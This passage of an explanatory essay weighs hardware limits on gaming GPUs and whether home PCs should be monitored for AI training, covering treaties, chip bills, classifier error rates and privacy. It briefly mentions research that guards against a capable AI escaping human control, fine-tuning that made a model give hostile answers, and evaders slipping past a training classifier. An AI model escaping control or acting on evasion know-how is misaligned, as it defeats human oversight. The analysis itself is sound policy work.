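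| LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Reply speeds equal the card's bandwidth divided by the 16 GB of weights it reads for each token. Lower bandwidth slows training much less, so the v2's limits affect chatting with a large model more than fine-tuning one.

The smaller memory does rule out some training. Full training of an 8-billion-parameter model with *BAdam* fits comfortably on an RTX 5090 but would leave only 4 GB for activations on the v2. However, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU in 2023, when no GeForce card (NVIDIA's gaming line) had more than 24 GB, so the v2 has enough memory for the same job.

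Lower bandwidth could make training slightly easier to detect, because the dip in power during each optimizer update should last longer. In full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each update would take at least 31 milliseconds instead of 23.

In May 2026, China blocked imports of the v2. The card met the American rules, and NVIDIA had designed it solely for the Chinese market.

Ordinary GeForce cards have built-in limits too, and one of these affects training more than the v2's reduced memory does. When a matrix unit multiplies 16-bit numbers, it adds up many products and can keep the running sum at 16 or 32 bits. Training programs normally use 32 bits because small rounding errors would otherwise build up. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the RTX 5090 can do about 419 trillion such operations a second with 16-bit sums, but only 210 trillion with 32-bit sums. NVIDIA's professional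 cards, including models based on the same chip design as a gaming card, run at full speed with both, so the slower rate is a product decision.

This reduction can nearly double the time a card needs for the large matrix multiplications in training. It hardly slows a chatbot's replies, because memory speed limits those, and games can often use the less precise sums. The limit is therefore fairly selective, although NVIDIA's likely motive is to sell more expensive cards to professionals. It still doesn't prevent fine-tuning at home. Avinash's RTX 4060, a GeForce card with the same restriction, finished a fine-tuning run within an hour.

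A chip's purpose also affects the rest of its design. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) compares two NVIDIA chips, the GH100 and the GB203. The GH100 is a data-centre chip built for large-scale training and scientific simulation, while the GB203, used in the RTX 5080, is built for real-time graphics and inference with limited power. The GH100 uses high-bandwidth memory, whereas gaming cards use cheaper, slower graphics memory.

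GeForce cards also lack fast direct links to each other. The RTX 3090 generation was the last with a connector for NVLink, so newer cards have to exchange data over PCIe. The best PCIe connection on an RTX 5090 carries about 64 GB a second in each direction, compared with 450 GB for NVLink on an H100. For training on two cards, each of which sends its gradients once per step, the difference looks like this:

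| Training run | Data sent per card and step | Over PCIe | Over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with a 40-million-parameter adapter | 0.08 GB | 1.3 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Full fine-tuning, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 GB | 47 ms | 7 ms |
| Full training, 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 2.2 s | 0.3 s |

The last row is hypothetical, since two gaming cards have far too little memory for such a model. It shows that the missing link becomes a serious obstacle as models grow but barely affects LoRA. Omitting the link and limiting memory is a reasonable way to make gaming cards unattractive for frontier-scale training, but it does little against small runs, which are also the hardest to detect.

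### Slowing a card only when necessary

A built-in limit applies all the time, even if the owner never trains anything. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) instead propose a chip that normally runs at full speed but can reduce its own resources on command. They are mainly concerned about a capable AI system that escapes human control, so the controls would have no software interface that such a system could reach. The command would come from a detector on the chip or from a trusted authority, which would have to sign it cryptographically.

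The researchers, a group at Princeton University that includes Wentzlaff, looked for resources that AI work depends on heavily. One is the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. They simulated an A100 and measured how much slower it ran language models when it had only an eighth of a resource, or when delays were eight times as long:

| Change | Reading prompts | Writing replies |
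|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | Up to 80% slower | Almost no effect |
| Longer L2 delays | Almost no effect | 80% slower |
| Longer delays in main graphics memory | Almost no effect | 30% slower |

Reading a prompt uses the same data many times, and a chip with a small cache has to keep fetching that data from main memory. Writing replies reuses little data, so longer delays matter more.

Training resembles prompt reading in this respect, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. An 80 percent drop in speed would make a job take five times as long, turning Avinash's 58 minutes into almost five hours. But Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, on a data-centre chip. Games also use the L2 cache, so a home user's game could slow down if the detector mistook it for training.

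Reducing the chip's clock speeds also worked. Running one clock at an eighth of its normal speed slowed prompt reading by 87 percent. But the researchers prefer the cache and memory controls because lower clock speeds slow almost every kind of program.

The chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs 5 to 30 seconds of readings, nearly all of the delay would come from detection. The paper does not cover detection, which is the harder problem on a home PC. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, ordinary use would trigger about seven false flags an hour. If each one halved a game's frame rate for 15 seconds, the player would get 30 frames a second instead of 60 for almost two minutes of every hour. That is better than a card that shuts down, but few people would choose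 to buy such a card.

### What lawful users lose

Mining Ethereum was legal in most countries, and some gamers did it at night to pay off their cards. NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter reduced that income without any finding of wrongdoing. It also created a market for programs that claimed to remove it, some of which contained malware, according to PC Gamer. However, buyers of new cards could learn of the limit beforehand, and NVIDIA didn't impose it on cards that people already owned.

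Chinese buyers of the RTX 5090 D got a less capable card for about the same money. It cost 16,499 yuan ($2,250), according to Tom's Hardware. Without China's 13 percent sales tax, that is about $1,990, almost exactly the American price of the full RTX 5090. The reduced performance affects a student who fine-tunes models for a thesis in the same way as a military laboratory, but the laboratory is more likely to have other chips.

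These limits can also harm people who don't use the cards for AI. The v2's smaller memory limits the size of the scenes a 3D artist can render. If the forum user was right about the RTX 5090 D, artists also couldn't combine several cards to render a film faster. A lock on power settings would affect gamers who tune their hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that owners of the earlier RTX 4090 D could still overclock their cards to make up for the missing cores.

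Tom's Hardware expected the RTX 5090 D to perform about as well as the RTX 5090 in games, even with AI functions such as frame generation, because it still had 31 percent more AI TOPS than the RTX 5080. Much stricter limits on AI work might make the next generation of games run worse, because upscalers, denoisers and radiance caches all run neural networks on the player's card.

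## Should personal computers be monitored for training?

A built-in limit on a graphics card slows some programs but sends no information about the owner. A monitor would leave the card at full speed and send someone a record of how the owner used it. Few people have argued for putting monitors in home computers, and even one of the strictest published plans for controlling AI training exempts those machines.

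### Where current proposals draw the line

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities until someone knows how to make it safe. Their draft sets these limits:

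- Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, fine-tuning and other further training would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP but below those limits would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Smaller runs would need no permission and no monitoring.

The draft counts any process that optimizes an AI's parameters as training, which seems to include running a game with a neural radiance cache. This hardly matters in practice, because at 2 × 10^15 FLOP an hour, the game would take more than 500 years of continuous play to reach 10^22 FLOP.

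The treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,824 and an RTX 5090 has 6,704, so it would take 38 of these gaming cards to exceed that threshold. The table shows how long permitted hardware would need to reach each limit. The times for gaming cards assume 10^14 FLOP a second per card, and those for the H100s follow from Scher and colleagues' estimate.

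| Limit | One RTX 5090 | 37 RTX 5090s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, approval needed | 3.2 years | 31 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, ban on further training of existing models | 32 years | 10 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, ban on all training | 317 years | 8.6 years | 2 years |

The owner of a single gaming card could ignore the treaty. The limit on large fine-tuning runs looks like the treaty's weakest, because someone with 16 undeclared H100s, worth about $500,000, could exceed it in under eleven weeks.

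Home computers would eventually become relevant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip threshold at the same pace, and after a little over three years it would reach a single RTX 5090. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Partly to avoid such monitoring, they would ban research that makes training more efficient. The ban would be a severe restriction, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

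Other plans depend on an intermediary between the user and the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies ignore every customer whose rented hardware is too small for frontier-scale training. The companies would verify the identity of the remaining customers, ask what they intend to run, compare their answers with readings from the hardware, and investigate unclear cases. They already hold much of the necessary data because they bill by the hour and by the chip. A home PC has no such intermediary, so no company has billing records to check or a contract that allows it to take readings.

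Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, address gaming cards directly. Their subject is a sealed processor that could prove to other countries how an AI chip's owner has used it. They conclude that consumer cards could probably do without one, for several reasons:

- States and large companies that trained on gaming cards at scale would risk discovery by intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors. Inspectors could also ask distributors to document a random sample of their sales.
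- There are probably too few gaming cards for a useful stockpile, and a buyer who took a large share of them would stand out.
- Training a very powerful model across a large number of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

Aarne and Petrie concede that gaming cards would still give malicious people enough computing power to fine-tune and run models. They don't expect this to be a significant threat, because such people would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models. That argument fails for any powerful model whose developer publishes the weights.

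Even if small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, Aarne and Petrie would advise against restricting new gaming cards, because the old ones couldn't realistically be recalled. They would rely on police and intelligence agencies instead. In a footnote, they suggest a milder measure, a small tax on chips that can run any program or have fast network connections. Most buyers might then choose something closer to a games console, on which it is difficult to run arbitrary software.

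### Laws and bills in 2026

No 2026 law or official proposal seems to require home computers to detect or report training. The closest U.S. measure is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Its first version would have covered the RTX 4090 and 5090 as well as data-centre chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*.

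Later drafts dropped gaming cards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. That version requires no security mechanism for products not designed or marketed for AI data centres, and it exempts every chip inside the United States. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) predicted that the act would appear in the Senate's defence bill too, but the Senate was still considering it in mid-November.

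Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). It would require licences for operating advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would affect gaming cards only if its definition of "advanced" covered them. Even then, a licence check would not necessarily reveal what a card is computing.

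Other rules also apply to large users. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chips for data centres that provide a lot of remote computing to Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule's threshold of 12 million in total processing performance equals about 1,800 RTX 5090s.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that EU regulators have no independent way to check the figures developers report. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, people who modify a general-purpose model generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, reaching that threshold would take an RTX 5090 more than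 ten years.

The most intrusive measure for consumers so far comes from Micro Center, an American electronics chain. It has asked buyers of the RTX 5090 for photo identification, where they will install the card and what they will use it for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*. Buyers also have to promise not to export the card. The form doesn't record the card's serial number, and TechRadar doubts in *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* that anyone could enforce the promise. Nobody checks afterwards whether buyers who listed gaming as the intended use are fine-tuning models.

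At least one American state, Montana, has moved in the opposite direction. In the preamble to its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature complains that governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions on private computing. The act's central section, *Right to compute* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), requires government restrictions on the lawful use of privately owned computers to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. It is unclear whether a monitor that only watches would count as a restriction. The section covers only government actions, so it wouldn't stop NVIDIA or Microsoft from adding their own monitor.

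### Could a small run cause serious harm?

An argument for monitoring home computers has to establish four claims:

1. Small training runs can cause serious harm.
2. A monitor's flags are reliable enough to act on.
3. Owners can't cheaply disable the monitor.
4. The gain in safety outweighs the cost to lawful users.

If any one of them is false, the argument fails.

The case for the first claim starts with the fact that fine-tuning builds on an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are open models, whose weights anyone can download. A person who fine-tunes one at home adds a tiny amount of computation to a model that cost millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that developers can't recall open models and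 that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed ones.

Removing a safeguard only matters if the model can do something dangerous without it, and the evidence on that is less alarming. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI had far more computing power and expertise than a hobbyist, so someone fine-tuning the same model at home would probably have achieved less. However, this result covers one model from August 2025, and each stronger open model gives fine-tuners a better starting point.

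Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time. An open model with 32 billion parameters showed the same effect more weakly. This is a reason for people to test the models they fine-tune, but only a weak reason for police to monitor fine-tuning.

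Developers can make open models harder to misuse before publishing them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such texts. By the formula 6ND, that much fine-tuning requires about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take a very fast gaming card a day and a half. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

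How quickly open models gain the abilities of closed ones also matters. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. It found that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though small models may do better on benchmarks than in actual use.

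Opponents of monitoring can argue that this lag gives defenders time. Aarne and Petrie expect those with the most computing power to stay ahead and use their better models to build countermeasures. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons, and that even defences that eventually work can arrive late. For example, developers may be able to fix a web browser within a few months, but vaccinating a population may take longer.

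Even if a fine-tuned model were dangerous, one person could publish it for everyone else to download, and a training monitor would not detect those users because they only run inference. To prevent the harm, the monitor would have to catch the first person before the upload, which by Avinash's timing could mean within an hour.

The claim that small runs can cause serious harm is plausible but so far unproven, and the release of one much more capable open model could settle it.

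### How many flags would be right?

Suppose that Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate of 98.9 percent and false-positive rate of 3.06 percent held in people's homes, and that a monitor checked 100 million PCs once, while 0.1 percent of them were training models. Nobody has measured such rates in people's homes or knows how many home PCs train models.

- Of the 100,000 PCs that are training, the monitor flags about 99,000.
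- Of the 99.9 million PCs that are doing something else, it flags about 3.06 million.

Only 3 percent of the flags are correct. Raising that to half would require cutting the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent, a thirtieth of the measured value.

Repeated checks could greatly reduce the share of other PCs that the monitor reports. If it reported a PC only after two checks had flagged it, and if errors in the checks were independent, the share would fall from 3.06 percent to 0.094 percent (3.06 percent of 3.06 percent). A third check would reduce it to 0.003 percent.

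But errors on the same PC are unlikely to be independent, because an owner who uses a program that resembles training will probably use it again. The last two columns of the table therefore assume that 1 percent of PCs regularly run a program that the monitor always mistakes for training. The other errors remain random, and the overall false-positive rate for a single check is still 3.06 percent.

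| Checks that must all raise a flag | Training PCs reported | Other PCs reported, independent errors | Share of reports that are right | Other PCs reported, with a repeated mistake | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98,900 | 3.06 million | 3% | 3.06 million | 3% |
| 2 | 97,800 | 93,500 | 51% | 1.04 million | 9% |
| 3 | 96,700 | 2,900 | 97% | 1.00 million | 9% |

If the monitor's errors are independent, it would appear very accurate after three checks. But if it always mistakes one common program for training, about a million people would still be under suspicion after those checks, and repeating them would not clear anyone. Tests on home PCs are needed to show which case is closer to reality, and none have done so.

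How the monitor combines its checks also matters. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a result every 15 seconds. If a single flag triggered a report, and errors were independent, the monitor would report 99.9 percent of all PCs within an hour.

Checking a second kind of evidence would help more than repeating the first check. A monitor that mistakes a renderer's power draw for training could check the program's name, though this would intrude more on the owner's privacy. The manufacturer could also exempt well-known renderers and games. That would remove many false flags, but it would give anyone who wanted to hide training a list of programs to imitate.

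Even a correct flag shows only that someone is training a model, which is legal. If one in 10,000 of the training PCs in the example were being used for something dangerous, the 3.16 million flags from a single check would include about ten such cases. At one hour per flag, about 1,700 investigators would need a year to review them all.

A supporter of monitoring could answer that a flag could trigger a closer look rather than an accusation. In Heim and colleagues' scheme, for example, the cloud company asks the customer for an explanation. This works for a company with a handful of very large customers. Even there, Heim and colleagues warn that an error rate of 5 percent may be far too high, because a false report to a regulator can have serious consequences. For a home PC, a closer look would mean questioning the owner or searching the machine.

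### Can owners be kept from switching it off?

Anyone with administrator rights can remove monitoring software or falsify its readings, so a lasting monitor would have to be part of the graphics card. If manufacturers added one to every new card from 2030, and people replaced their cards evenly over six years, half the cards in use would still lack a monitor in 2033. People could still fine-tune models on those older cards as they do today.

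*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such hardware doesn't have to withstand every attack. It only has to show signs of tampering, as the seals of nuclear inspectors do. A seal deters people if someone comes to look at it, and the arithmetic of inspections favours small users. If inspectors examine a random share p of all chips, the chance that they find at least one of n altered chips is

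1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in 1,000, a company that had altered 1,000 chips would have a 63 percent chance of being discovered, compared with 0.1 percent for a person who had altered one card. Checking 100 million PCs at that rate would require 100,000 home visits, and an owner might have broken a seal just to replace a fan.

The people most likely to remove a monitor include those it is supposed to find. If half of the dangerous users in the example removed it, the monitor would find five instead of ten, while the 3.06 million false flags would stay the same. Still, many laws work even though determined people can break them. Most owners never change the settings their computers came with, and a monitor might catch a careless criminal who had never heard of it.

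Foster's proposed licence could discourage owners from disabling a monitor. If a card stopped working without a valid licence, and the licence depended on an intact monitor, anyone who disabled the monitor would also lose the use of the card. The proposal doesn't include such a monitor, but adding one would be technically compatible with it. However, a court order, a mistake or a failed server could then disable a privately owned card from outside the home.

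Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites NVIDIA's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and replies that the bill's text rules out all three. Huizenga's version of the bill says that it must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A monitor that home users couldn't easily disable might need such a mechanism, which both NVIDIA and the bill's supporters say they don't want.

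### The cost to lawful users

The closest precedent for searching private devices for forbidden activity is a plan Apple announced in August 2021. Before uploading photos to Apple's cloud service, iPhones would have compared them with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Two months later, fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a general argument against scanning on users' devices. Apple gave up the plan in 2022.

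Abelson and colleagues argue that this kind of scanning makes everyone less secure without reliably catching criminals. A scanner on the device needs access to private data, so attackers who take control of it get that access too. Whoever controls the list of targets can add new ones, and the owner can't tell whether the phone is looking for abuse images or political leaflets. The only limits on the search are policies, which a government can change. The researchers also object to searching everyone's device without reason to suspect its owner. Criminals can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, or create harmless files that set it off.

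A training monitor that traces every program's use of the graphics card needs high privileges, and a flaw in it would expose millions of computers at once. Its maker could also update the classifier to look for something else, such as cryptocurrency mining or a banned messaging app. Websites can already run calculations on a visitor's graphics card, so a malicious page might be able to trigger a false flag deliberately by making the visitor's PC look as if it were training a model.

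In other respects, a training monitor would be less dangerous than a photo scanner. Someone who stole NVML readings would get a record of activity but no pictures or messages. The public could also inspect the classifier, whereas a collection of abuse images can't be published. But access to the classifier could also help people evade it. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, an evader who could study the classifier and trained with LoRA escaped detection more than half the time.

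Another objection is that monitoring would take some control of a computer away from its owner. A personal computer can run any program its owner can write or obtain. In a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a government or company dislikes. The nearest substitute is an ordinary computer with spyware, which has to hide from the owner or resist removal. Doctorow was talking mainly about copyright, but his argument applies well to training, because training consists of the same multiplications as many other programs.

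In *Legislative findings* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), Montana's legislature derives a fundamental right to own and use computers from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises the law for making freedom the default and requiring the government to justify exceptions. Supporters of monitoring can answer that such rights have limits, and that people already accept registration plates on cars they own. The comparison is only partly apt, because a plate identifies a car on public roads but doesn't record what its owner does with it in private.

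Monitoring could also concentrate power. A government that knew who was training models could find people building a tool to evade censorship. A dominant company might use the same information against competitors. NVIDIA's licence for GeForce drivers already forbids most uses in data centres, where the company wants to sell more expensive chips, and a monitor would help it find violators. Large AI companies train in their own data centres and would lose nothing from restrictions on home computers, while a start-up that tests its first ideas on a few gaming cards might have to explain its work to a regulator.

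Scher and colleagues take the danger of authoritarian misuse seriously, because their own treaty would track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of an extremely powerful AI. They also propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. This is a serious defense of a treaty that covers large clusters, but it gives little support to monitoring home PCs, which the treaty doesn't cover and which can't train such an AI on their own.

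### Can safeguards reduce that cost?

One safeguard for ordinary people is a high reporting threshold, such as 10^22 FLOP, which almost no home user would reach. But that threshold would also exclude the 8-billion-parameter LoRA run described earlier, which is about 30,000 times smaller. It would also make a monitor in the home hardly necessary. Heim and colleagues describe an upper limit on any customer's computing, which is the hardware's top speed multiplied by the time available. An RTX 5090 running nonstop at its full 16-bit speed would need about nine months to reach 10^22 FLOP, so sales records would be enough to find the few buyers with enough cards to reach the threshold quickly.

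Thresholds can also change, so users shouldn't assume that today's will last. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, unless a leading state vetoed the change. They mention halving the cluster limit to 8 H100s, which would reduce the permitted number of RTX 5090s from 37 to 18. The Chip Security Act has loosened so far, from covering the best gaming cards to exempting them.

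Another safeguard is to use readings that don't reveal content. These protect the training data but, for the same reason, can't show whether a fine-tuning run is harmful. Heim and colleagues, who face the same problem in cloud computing, consider it unacceptable for cloud companies to inspect customers' code and data. They hope that secure areas inside data-centre chips will let customers prove a single fact, such as which dataset they used, without revealing anything else. Researchers have yet to validate this in everyday operation. Even if it worked on gaming cards, someone would have to decide which facts a private person must prove.

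Public oversight could address some of the fears about power. A law could require publication of the classifier, a court order before anyone links a flag to a name, and regular reports on how many flags were wrong. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between chips that apply one fixed set of rules to every user and chips that an authority can restrict for particular users. Fixed rules make it much harder to single out a critic or a competitor, but they don't make the flags more accurate, and millions of people would still have to explain what their computers had been doing.

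Whether monitoring is worth its remaining drawbacks depends partly on the alternatives. Under *Definitions* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), a government interest is compelling only if less restrictive means can't achieve it. There are less restrictive ways to address many of the feared harms. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data of open models, and software companies can use stronger models to find security flaws first. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works whether the customer fine-tuned a model at home, rented one or used none.
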